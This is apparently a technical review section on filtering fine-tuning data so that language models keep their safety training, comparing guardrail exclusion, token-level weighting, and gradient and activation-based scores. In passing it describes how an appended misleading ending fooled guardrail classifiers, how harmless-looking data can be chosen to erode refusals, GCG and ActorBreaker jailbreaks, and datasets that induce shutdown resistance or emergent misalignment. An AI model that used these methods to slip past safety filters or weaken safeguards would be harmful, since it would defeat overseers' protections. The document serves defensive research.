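*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tested exclusion on task data that a customer might upload to a fine-tuning service. The researchers used a guardrail model to remove flagged examples from PureBad, a set of openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' work, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the rest. The paper reports the percentage of responses to AdvBench's harmful requests that were judged safe. Subtracting that from 100 gives the harmful-response rates used here. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 9.8%.

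| Guardrail model and training responses | Harmful examples missed (%) | Harmful-response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 96.7 |
| Granite Guardian, original responses | 3 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, original responses | 18 | 43.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, misleading ending added | 22 | 73.1 |
| Granite Guardian, misleading ending added | 34 | 85.2 |

Excluding the examples that Granite Guardian flagged prevented most of the damage, but the test is unusual because every example in PureBad was harmful. If PureBad has 100 examples, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment, a 3% miss rate leaves only three for training. The filtered model was therefore hardly trained, and its general knowledge scores stayed almost the same as the original model's.

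Other experiments mixed PureBad with GSM8K maths problems, with safety data, or with both. The table compares exclusion with a token-level method from the same paper, which keeps every example but limits what the model learns from its unsafe parts:

| Fine-tuning data | No filter (%) | Exclusion (%) | Token-level method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad only | 96.7 | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| GSM8K with 5% PureBad | 95.8 | 44.8 | 5.0 |
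| PureBad and safety data | 31.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K, PureBad and safety data (9:1:1) | 10.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |

Exclusion left a much higher harmful-response rate with 5% harmful data than with PureBad alone. A likely reason is that GSM8K added many more training steps, which gave the model more opportunity to learn from the harmful examples the filter missed. GSM8K itself may also have weakened refusals. There are no reported results for a model trained on clean GSM8K, which would separate these causes.

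Adding safety data had a large effect. In the 9:1:1 mixture, where the mixing ratio is about 0.09, the model was almost as safe as the original even without a filter, but the experiments didn't measure over-refusal. The 0.8% rate is particularly hard to interpret because, after exclusion, that model trained almost entirely on safety data.

The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between runs. Cao and colleagues found gaps of up to 26 points between seeds. Exclusion's improvements of 76 and 51 points without safety data are well above that, as is the token-level method's 40-point lead over exclusion on GSM8K with 5% PureBad. The token-level method's 10-point lead on PureBad alone could be due to chance.

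### Responses that are only partly unsafe

A single label for a whole response works badly when only part of the response is harmful. Keeping the example trains the model on the harmful part, and dropping it loses the useful part.

Text added to harmful responses can also mislead the guardrail model. The researchers ended every PureBad response with a claim that it contained nothing harmful and that earlier statements should be ignored, and Granite Guardian's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%. For Llama Guard 3, they added "No, I won't do that." The miss rate rose by only four points, but the fine-tuned model's harmful-response rate rose by 29 points. Some harmful examples may do more damage than others, so the number missed doesn't fully predict how harmful the fine-tuned model becomes.

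Running two guardrail models and dropping any example that either one flags would offer some protection, but would also produce more false positives. Llama Guard 3 missed 19% of examples with the ending that made Granite Guardian miss 34%, so the pair could miss at most 19%.

The token-level method runs the guardrail model on the response repeatedly, adding five tokens each time. The STAR score is the probability *v* that the response so far is safe. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises during an opening refusal, drops sharply as the response introduces a script for robbing a bank's database, and rises again at the final refusal.

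The score then sets the weights of two terms in the training loss:

$$L = \sum_t \left[ v_t \, L_{\text{task}}(t) + (1 - v_t)\,\lambda \, L_{\text{KL}}(t) \right]$$

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss on token *t*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's, which discourages the model from changing. With λ at 0.5, the paper's usual setting, a passage with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 on the first term and 0.05 on the second. With a score of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.45.

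A misleading ending can't raise the scores of earlier passages, because the guardrail model scores them before processing the ending. The token-level method gave a harmful-response rate of 15.4% in the test where exclusion with Granite Guardian gave 85.2%. It also did little harm to task accuracy. On GSM8K with 5% PureBad, accuracy was 36.39%, compared with 34.65% for exclusion and 32.98% without a filter.

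The main drawback is the extra time that scoring takes. Processing 100 PureBad examples took 0.43 minutes on eight A40 graphics processors, so 10,000 similar examples would take about 43 minutes. Scoring after every token would take more than three hours.

The researchers also prove a limit on how harmful the fine-tuned model can become:

$$\text{Harm}(\theta) \leq \text{Harm}(\text{original}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

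Here ε is the average divergence between the two models' responses, and δ is the guardrail model's worst-case miss rate. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because one step of the proof establishes the limit without δ, for any training method that produces the same divergence. Also, when ε reaches 0.5, the square root equals 1, and the limit allows every response to be harmful.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes giving zero weight to the tokens with the highest risk scores across the whole dataset. A risky example can therefore lose many tokens while others lose none.

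### Public safety datasets after exclusion

Exclusion can also clean safety data from outside sources. Fang and colleagues removed examples labelled unsafe or lacking a response from Aegis and BeaverTails, then mixed the rest into their five sets of task data at a ratio of 0.1. The average harmful-response rates were:

| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) | Mistral (%) |
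|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Generated by the model, then revised | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Aegis made three models safer and OLMo 2 less safe. BeaverTails raised the rate by 13 to 26 points in every model except Mistral, which was already very unsafe.

The increases with BeaverTails are far larger than the variation between runs. Aegis's benefit to Llama 3, a reduction of 2.66 points, is less certain. It is about four standard errors if the errors on the five tasks are independent, but only about two if they rise and fall together.

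Mixing in OLMo 2's original alignment data lowered its rate to 0.60%, so safety data don't always harm the model. Each dataset may pull a model towards its own standard of safety, which would explain the whole pattern. Aegis would then make models below its standard safer and models above it less safe. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why BeaverTails might weaken refusals

Fang and colleagues attribute the problem to low-quality or noisy examples, again without testing the cause. Label errors are one candidate. In Ji, Liu and colleagues' *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset, crowdworkers agreed on whether an example was safe 81.68% of the time. If workers make mistakes independently, and equally often on safe and unsafe examples, their error rate *e* satisfies

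$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8168$$

This gives an error rate of about 10%. Since workers labelled 55.36% of examples unsafe, roughly 13% of the examples a single worker labelled safe would actually be unsafe. A set of 717 safety examples would contain about 93 harmful ones. This estimate is rough because many disagreements probably concern borderline cases, as *CourtGuard* (2026) points out.

Combining several workers' labels would reduce the errors, but only if the filter uses the combined label. The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct examples, because several workers judged each one. If a filter treats every label separately, an example that two workers called unsafe and one called safe will get through once.

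Response style is another possible explanation. Ji and colleagues generated the answers with Alpaca-7B, which performed poorly in their own safety tests. They count an example as safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, so a safe answer doesn't have to be a refusal. For example, someone might ask how to get revenge on a neighbour and receive advice to talk things over. That answer is harmless, but training on thousands like it could teach a model to answer hostile requests directly, even when any direct answer would be harmful.

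*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) offers some support for this. A classifier labelled 19% of the harmless BeaverTails examples as unhelpful. If most refusals are among those examples, most of the remaining answers engage with the request.

Two other experiments kept BeaverTails prompts but replaced the answers with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with stronger safety alignment. *Representation Noising* (2024) needed a safe answer for each harmful question, so it generated new ones and checked them with a classifier. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* used Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to give base models safety alignment similar to that model's. Neither experiment compared the original answers with the new ones, so they don't show how much the answers matter.

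Part of the measured harm may also come from different definitions of "safe". WildGuard, which scored the models' responses, agrees only moderately with human labels on SafeRLHF, a related dataset that shares prompts with BeaverTails. A model could learn to give answers that BeaverTails workers would accept but WildGuard would flag. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabels BeaverTails with Granite Guardian to match its own criteria.

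A direct test would train one model on each of three datasets with the same number of BeaverTails prompts. The first would keep answers that the original workers labelled safe, the second would keep only those that WildGuard also accepts, and the third would pair the prompts with refusals. If the second model were safer than the first, that would suggest that labelling affects safety. If the third were safer still, that would suggest that response style does too.

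A filter for safety data could check for refusal and compliance as well as harmful content. *Granite Guardian* (2024) treats these as separate questions, which would let a developer find harmless answers that still comply with a harmful request.

### Damage that remains after exclusion

Even a good content filter may leave safety damage behind. In an early demonstration, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, examined LLaVA, a model that takes images and text and was built by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text-only chat model. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data, and the researchers retrained the model without them.

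Of 200 unsafe text requests from XSTest, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna complied with 9.5%, the original LLaVA with 26.5% and the retrained LLaVA with 22.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the rates were 5.5%, 10.0% and 6.5%. Each retrained model complied with only seven or eight fewer requests than the original LLaVA, but harmful responses also fell on AdvBench and when the researchers retrained with LoRA.

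Zong and colleagues note that Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples. Harmless examples could also have caused some of the remaining damage, and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) points out that content filters aren't designed to find those.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, tried to identify harmful task data without a guardrail model. Their method, ForgetFilter, has five steps:

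1. Fine-tune a model on all the task data.
2. Train it further on safe examples, usually for 1,000 steps.
3. Measure how much less closely its answers match each original training answer.
4. Drop every example whose match score has fallen by more than 0.1.
5. Return to the original model and fine-tune it on the remaining data.

ForgetFilter works because further safety training makes a large enough model forget unsafe examples faster than ordinary ones. For example, it drops an example if the word overlap between the model's output and the example's answer falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but keeps it if the overlap falls only to 0.75.

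When half the data were unsafe, the filter's F1 score was 90.6 for biased examples, 84.7 for toxic ones and 72.2 for harmful conversations. Filtering reduced LLaMA-7B's bias score after fine-tuning from 0.57 to 0.08 and its toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.11, while question-answering performance improved slightly. Safety training after ordinary fine-tuning gave even lower bias and toxicity, but question-answering scores fell by seven to nine points.

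Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the filtered model refused harmful requests. Their filtering method needs safe examples that match the kind of harm in the data. When the safe examples came from a different category, the model forgot unsafe and ordinary examples at similar rates, so the filter could not separate them.

Some datasets have harmful effects that are hard to recognise by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

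That result is a reason to ask a language-model judge what a dataset might teach, as well as whether its content is harmful. Ye and colleagues searched for surprising datasets, so their results don't show how often such effects occur in ordinary fine-tuning data.

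## Excluding examples by their predicted effect on the model

To catch harmful examples that look harmless and get past guardrail models, a filter has to score each example by how training on it would change the model. In principle, a developer could measure this by fine-tuning the model with and without each example and comparing the results. For 10,000 examples, this would take 10,001 training runs, and random variation between runs would hide the effect of almost any single example. Practical filters therefore estimate the effect from gradients or activations, or with a separately trained ranker.

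### An early gradient score

An early demonstration came from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*. They compared the gradient *g(z)* of each harmless example with two averages. One came from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and the other from harmful requests paired with refusals:

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

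The subtraction cancels whatever the two averages share, such as the subject of the requests. For example, if *g(z)* is (2, 1), $g_{\text{harm}}$ is (3, 1) and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is (3, −1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. The shared first component adds 6 to both products, so it doesn't affect the score.

After training on 100 high-scoring examples, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions. The experiment shows that a small, harmless-looking subset can make a model much less safe, but it does not show that the rest of the dataset is safe.

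Attackers could also use the method to pick harmless-looking data that break a model's safeguards. The full paper, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He et al., 2024), acknowledges this risk and limits its experiments to models that already had an unaligned version.

### How GradShield scores an example

*GradShield* starts from the ideal measurement, the average safety of models trained without an example minus the average safety of models trained with it. It approximates this with one dot product:

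$$\text{score}(z) = u(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta S$$

Here *S* measures the original model's safety, and *u(z)* is the gradient of the loss on example *z* after any adjustment by the training algorithm. Training moves the weights against *u(z)*, so an example with a positive score lowers safety. If *u(z)* is (2, −1) and the gradient of *S* is (1, −1), the score is 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step lowers *S* by about 0.03.

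GradShield defines *S* as the model's raw score for "I" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, minus its raw score for "Sure". It uses this difference because the harmful-response rate has no useful gradient. Safety-aligned models tend to begin refusals with "I", as in "I cannot". When the researchers trained three models on data with harmful examples, "Sure" replaced "I" as the most likely first word within about 10 to 25 steps.

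One harmful request is enough to compute GradShield's score, since scores based on a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others. The method also seems fairly robust to the choice of words. When the researchers began every harmful training answer with "I can help with this", the harmful-response rate was 100% without a filter and 7% with GradShield.

A proof in the paper supports the approximation when the learning rate $\eta$ is small. The estimated effect is proportional to $\eta$, while the error grows with $n\eta^2$ over $n$ training steps, so the relative error grows with $n\eta$. The longest runs take about 690 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, so $n\eta$ is about 0.2. The proof does not specify the constants, and the practical score uses only the original weights rather than an average over training, so the evidence for the score is mainly experimental.

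### An adaptive threshold

A fixed cut-off would suit some datasets and not others, so GradShield sets one for each dataset:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data and test its safety. If it passes, keep it and stop.
2. Otherwise, score every example. Fit one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two.
3. If the mixture fits much better, drop the examples that score above the lower group. If not, drop those more than two standard deviations above the mean.
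4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining data, then test its safety and task performance.
5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it performs the task badly, raise it. Repeat from step 4, and reject the dataset if no version passes within the allowed number of rounds.

The two-standard-deviation rule removes little data when no distinct harmful group exists. If the scores followed a single bell curve, it would drop about 25 of 1,100 examples.

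The procedure depends heavily on the safety test in steps 1 and 4. A model with a hidden trigger phrase could pass the test and still be dangerous, and the researchers explicitly exclude such attacks.

### Implicitly and explicitly harmful data

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 added examples. They used three kinds of added examples. The identity-shift examples resemble the obedience training in Qi and colleagues' work and contain nothing openly harmful. LATharm pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and RTA contains toxic conversations. The harmful-response rate is the share of 100 AdvBench requests that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of common refusals. The original model's rate was between 0% and 4%.

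| Defence | Identity shift (%, ± standard deviation of five runs) | LATharm (%) | RTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 ± 11.6 | 98 | 16 |
| Llama Guard | 53 ± 25.4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 29 ± 13.5 | 75 | 21 |
| Safety examples added | 8 ± 3.6 | 93 | 0 |
| GradShield | 1 ± 0.8 | 1 | 6 |

Llama Guard worked well on LATharm, where the harm is obvious from the text. On the identity-shift data, its 22-point reduction is 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, while GradShield's 74-point reduction is about 14 standard errors. Adding 100 safety examples worked nearly as well as GradShield on the identity-shift data but barely helped against LATharm.

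OpenAI Moderation's scores did not separate the identity-shift examples from harmless ones, yet filtering with them cut the rate by 46 points. The filter may have caught a few especially influential examples, but *GradShield* doesn't report how many examples each filter removed.

Only the identity-shift results come from several runs. The six-point gap between Llama Guard and GradShield on LATharm is a difference of six responses in one run, so a content filter like Llama Guard may work just as well as GradShield on openly harmful data.

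GradShield had little effect on task performance. On the identity-shift data, the summarisation score was 0.51 with or without it. When the researchers combined LATharm with news classification, GSM8K or two sets of science questions, GradShield lowered the harmful-response rate from 96–99% to 0–5% and changed accuracy by at most four points on 100 test questions.

The adaptive threshold mattered when much of the data was harmful. When 50% of the data was harmful, the rate was 26% with the first threshold and 1% with the adaptive one. When 90% was harmful, the rates were 95% and 25%.

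GradShield needs a safe model to compute its scores. When the researchers used a model already trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful from harmless examples, and models trained on the filtered data became highly harmful.

A more important limitation is that every training set included data the researchers had added as a source of harm. They also scored Alpaca, but only as harmless data, and its scores were generally lower than those of the harmful sets. The experiments therefore don't show whether GradShield could find the Alpaca examples that weaken a model's refusals. They also don't measure over-refusal, although a filter that adds no refusals to the data is less likely to cause it than extra safety data is.

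### Gradient scores for a million examples

Storing full gradients for a million examples is impractical. SimpleLoRIF, a method from Reddy and colleagues, compresses them:

1. A small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, processes each example, and the program computes gradients only in its last four blocks of layers.
2. A random projection shrinks each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 table. This preserves dot products on average.
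3. Two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*, approximate the table, so each layer needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

The similarity of two examples is then a sum over the layers:

$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

For one layer with *u* = (1, 2), *u′* = (2, 1), *v* = (1, 0) and *v′* = (3, 1), the dot products are *u* · *u′* = 4 and *v* · *v′* = 3, and their product is 12. Writing out the two full tables, multiplying matching entries and adding the results also gives 12.

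Stopping at four blocks made scoring about 92% faster. Reddy and colleagues chose four by testing how well the scores predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. They measured this by AUC, here the probability that a newly solved problem scores higher than one that isn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for two, but a number that works for maths may not be the best for safety.

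The researchers applied SimpleLoRIF to Tülu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples that contains task and safety data. They scored each example by its similarity to clusters of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF and removed the highest-scoring 20%. The remaining data, released in October 2026, form SafeTulu.

### What SafeTulu changes

Reddy and colleagues trained four models on each version of the data, with three random seeds. They tested the models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench using two attacks. GCG appends a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. ActorBreaker approaches the harmful request gradually, through several innocent-looking questions. These are the harmful-response rates under GCG, with standard errors:

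| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | OLMo 2 1B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 0.3 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 46.3 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.0 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 0.7 |
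| SafeTulu | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

The paper's headline 22% reduction is relative. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 points. Random removal is the essential control because it shows the effect of training on fewer examples. SafeTulu outperformed random removal by 2.7 to 15 points, and every gap is at least 2.5 standard errors.

The result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama is weaker than the 4.7 points suggest, because random removal accounts for 2.0 of them and SafeTulu's lead over the judge is only 1.8 standard errors. Under ActorBreaker, SafeTulu's lead over random removal ranged from 2.7 to 6.0 points, about two standard errors for each model. Any one lead could be due to chance, but it is encouraging that all four are in the same direction.

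The judge was a Qwen 3 8B model that rated each example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content. Tülu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so a 20% quota may have forced the judge to discard mild or useful examples. Reddy and colleagues tested other quotas on the smaller Llama:

| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, harmful-response rate (%) | 38.0 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
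| SimpleLoRIF, harmful-response rate (%) | 38.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 39.0 |

SimpleLoRIF still does better by 4.7 points, or about three standard errors, when each filter is used at its best quota. But its benefit disappeared at a quota of 40%, so a developer can't assume that a stricter filter is safer.

Filtering did not clearly make the models more likely to refuse harmless requests, which they often refused even without it. On OR-Bench, the refusal rate stayed at about 65% for Qwen, fell from 70.9% to 67.1% for the smaller Llama and from 68.6% to 66.5% for the larger one, and rose from 49.5% to 51.1% for OLMo. All four differences are within 1.2 standard errors.

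Accuracy on six tests changed by at most 2.3 points for the two Llama models and OLMo. Qwen's scores rose by 2 to 9 points, but removing examples at random produced similar gains on most tests. Results from the runs on the full dataset also varied widely, with a standard error of 8.2 points on GSM8K.

### The examples SafeTulu leaves out

SimpleLoRIF dropped 39% of the WildJailbreak examples and 41% of the WildGuardMix examples in Tülu 3's safety data, about twice its overall removal rate. For example, it removed a short, standard refusal of a request about illegal pornography but kept a longer refusal that declines to help with a dogfight and suggests legal activities with dogs.

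The scoring rule may explain this. Reddy and colleagues measure similarity to unsafe answers but don't subtract similarity to refusals, so an example could score highly just because its request concerns a harmful subject. A larger quota would probably remove even more of the safety data, which might also explain the reversal at 40%. The researchers' online tool can restrict the filter to chosen subsets, so it would be easy to test whether protecting the safety data gives better results.

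SimpleLoRIF distinguished between task examples that the judge treated alike. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three maths subsets, while SimpleLoRIF removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. In one of these subsets, SimpleLoRIF removed solutions containing Python error messages at 1.71 times the subset's average rate. In another subset, it removed simple requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the average rate.

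Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may reinforce compliance, but they stress that they found only correlations. Removing just the solutions with error messages and retraining the model would test one of these correlations.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can trace emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code leads to misconduct in unrelated conversations. They collected harmful replies that two models trained on such code gave to questions unrelated to programming, then compared the gradients of these replies with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

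The AUC, here the probability that an insecure example scores higher than a secure one, was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Part of this difference in scores between insecure and secure examples could come from familiarity, since both models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. Repeating the test on models trained on the secure code would help rule that out.

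A filter has to work before fine-tuning, but the original models gave AUCs of only 0.431 and 0.552. The filter would also need examples of the harmful replies, which don't exist until a model has become misaligned. The method therefore looks more useful for investigating a misaligned model than for preventing misalignment.

### Activation scores

Computing activations requires only a forward pass, so it takes much less compute than computing gradients. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* introduced LARF, which first looks for the layer that most influences refusals. The researchers scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% and 20%, then counted how many of 110 harmless requests with alarming verbs, such as "kill time", the model refused. In Llama 3, changing layer 13 had the largest effect.

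LARF then takes each example's activations *r* at that layer, at the end of the response. It compares them with the average activations for 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and for the same requests paired with refusals:

$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

This has the same structure as He and colleagues' score, with activations in place of gradients.

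*DataShield*, from June 2026, instead measures how far a training answer would pull the model towards compliance. It averages a layer's activations over 100 harmful answers, subtracts the average over 100 refusals of the same requests, and scales the difference to a length of 1. This gives a compliance direction *v*. For a training answer *y′* and the model's own answer *y*, the score is

$$\text{score} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v$$

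where *h* is the average activation over an answer. If *h(y′)* is (3, 2), *h(y)* is (1, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the end of the prompt in place of *h(y)*. It chooses the layer where the compliance direction best separates harmful answers from refusals.

The researchers report a correlation above 0.9 between each dataset's average score and GPT-4's compliance ratings. But these datasets included plain refusals and stock acceptances such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted". Telling those apart is much easier than ranking thousands of helpful answers.

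Both papers also fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, was 12.8%. With DataShield's ranking of Alpaca, training on the highest-scoring examples raised the rate to 63.8%, and training on the lowest-scoring examples reduced it to 1.5%. Training on random examples raised it to 36.8%.

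Answer length may account for some of this gap. In LARF's ranking of the same data for Llama 3, the top examples averaged 354 tokens per answer and the bottom ones 47. Longer answers give a model more text to learn from. A model trained on very short answers might also give replies too brief to be harmful. Neither paper matched the examples for length.

### Damage that remains after filtering

The more realistic test is to remove the riskiest examples and train on the rest. *DataShield* removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The table gives harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4. It leaves out the Dolly results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 because the paper repeats the same figures across those rows.

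| Model and task data | Before fine-tuning (%) | No filter (%) | He and colleagues' score (%) | LARF (%) | DataShield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 26.8 |

DataShield lowered the rate by 29 to 35 points in the three cases with severe damage, more than any difference between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Its lead over LARF is at most eight points and could easily be due to chance, since the paper reports no spread between runs for this test.

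Even so, between a third and a half of the added harm remained in those three cases. The researchers attribute the loss of safety to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, which would explain why filtering can't remove it completely. Suppose each example in the riskiest fifth pushes the model towards compliance three times as hard as each of the others. Out of every 100 examples, the riskiest 20 would contribute 60 units of push and the other 80 would contribute 80 units. Removing the riskiest 20 would still leave 57% of the total push.

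The test has no control that removes examples at random, and it includes no results for task accuracy or over-refusal. The missing accuracy results matter because the filter tends to remove useful kinds of data. In Dolly, brainstorming and open questions were much more common among the highest-scoring examples, while classification and questions about a supplied passage dominated the lowest-scoring ones.

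*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF) includes a random-removal control, with three runs. The researchers removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from code, medical and maths datasets and trained three models on each. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4 was 22.8% with random removal and 20.1% with LARF. Task scores differed by less than a point.

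The benefit depended on the subject. LARF lowered the rate by four to six percentage points for code but by less than one for maths. On medical data, it lowered the rate from 26.3% to 20.3% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reductions were 0.5 and 0.8 points (two and three responses out of 400).

### Training a ranker

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, treat filtering as an optimisation problem. Each training example *i* has a weight $w_i$ that depends on the ranker's parameters ω. For a given ω, training produces the model $\theta_\omega$ that minimises the weighted average of the losses $L_i$ on the *N* training examples:

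$$\frac{w_1 L_1(\theta) + \dots + w_N L_N(\theta)}{N}$$

The ranker adjusts ω so that this model also does well on a separate safe dataset, which means making its average loss on the *M* safe examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{L^{\text{safe}}_1(\theta_\omega) + \dots + L^{\text{safe}}_M(\theta_\omega)}{M}$$

The full method trains two copies of the model at once, one on the weighted task data alone and the other on both the task data and the safe data. If an example's loss is 0.9 in the first copy and 1.4 in the second, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so its weight goes down. After training the ranker, the developer keeps the examples with the highest weights.

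In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues save memory by dropping the copy trained only on task data. The update then depends on the example's loss in the remaining copy rather than the gap between the two copies' losses. This resembles a filter that penalises high perplexity, except that the scoring model is also being trained on safe examples.

SEAL was tested on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, with 20% of the data removed. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. For Llama 3, the win rate was 69.3% with SEAL and 56.3% with random removal. Adding safety data without filtering gave 64.5%, and adding it while filtering with SEAL gave 77.3%. These win rates measure only how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses, not how many responses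 were still harmful.

The ranker could have done well on this test just by learning to recognise the source of each example. The safe dataset and the ordinary instructions both came from SlimOrca, while the unsafe examples came from a different source. In a separate test on harmless task data, SEAL's win rate on harmful requests was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random removal. There is therefore little evidence that SEAL can find examples that degrade safety in harmless data.

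### Which harmless examples are risky?

The filters differ in which harmless examples they treat as risky. LARF flags long answers written as lists. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked highest for Llama 3.1, 872 had this format, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000. DataShield also ranks long answers as risky. SimpleLoRIF, by contrast, tends to remove direct tasks, and in six of the eleven major subsets of Tülu 3, the examples it removed were clearly shorter than the ones it kept.

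Different datasets and models could explain some of this disagreement. But Li and colleagues found that reformatting answers as lists usually made models safer, so a rule such as dropping all lists would be unwise. Running the filters on the same dataset and checking how much their removed examples overlap would show whether they detect the same problem.

### Cost, reference data and transfer

The costs differ by orders of magnitude. In *DataShield*, the researchers timed several methods on 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama 3 and L40 graphics processors:

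| Method | Time (hours) | Graphics processors | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.17 | 1 | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal |
| DataShield | 0.5 | 1 | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal |
| He and colleagues' score | 3.5 | 1 | harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals |
| SEAL | 40 | 2 | a large safe dataset (112,000 examples in its main test) |

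LARF's search for the right layer involves about 9,000 short replies, but a developer needs to do it only once per model.

SimpleLoRIF took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors to score all of Tülu 3. *GradShield* estimates that scoring adds about 25% to a four-epoch fine-tuning job, or about one extra epoch. If the first model fails the safety test, the developer has to train it again, which brings the total to nine epochs instead of four.

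The reference data determine what kind of harm a filter can find. For instance, a filter whose reference set has no examples of financial fraud may miss training data that weaken refusals on that subject. LARF's 100 requests cover 20 categories chosen to match the harms in its test sets, so LARF might do worse on other kinds of harm. GradShield's single request requires the least computation, but the researchers checked its consistency only across ten requests from one test set.

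Scores from a small model can sometimes guide the training of a larger one. SimpleLoRIF's scores came from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet SafeTulu improved models from three families with up to 8 billion parameters. In the emergent misalignment test, transfer between models worked in only one direction. The Mistral model's gradients still separated insecure from secure code when the target replies came from Qwen, with an AUC of 0.832. In the reverse direction, the AUC was 0.247, so secure code usually got the higher score.

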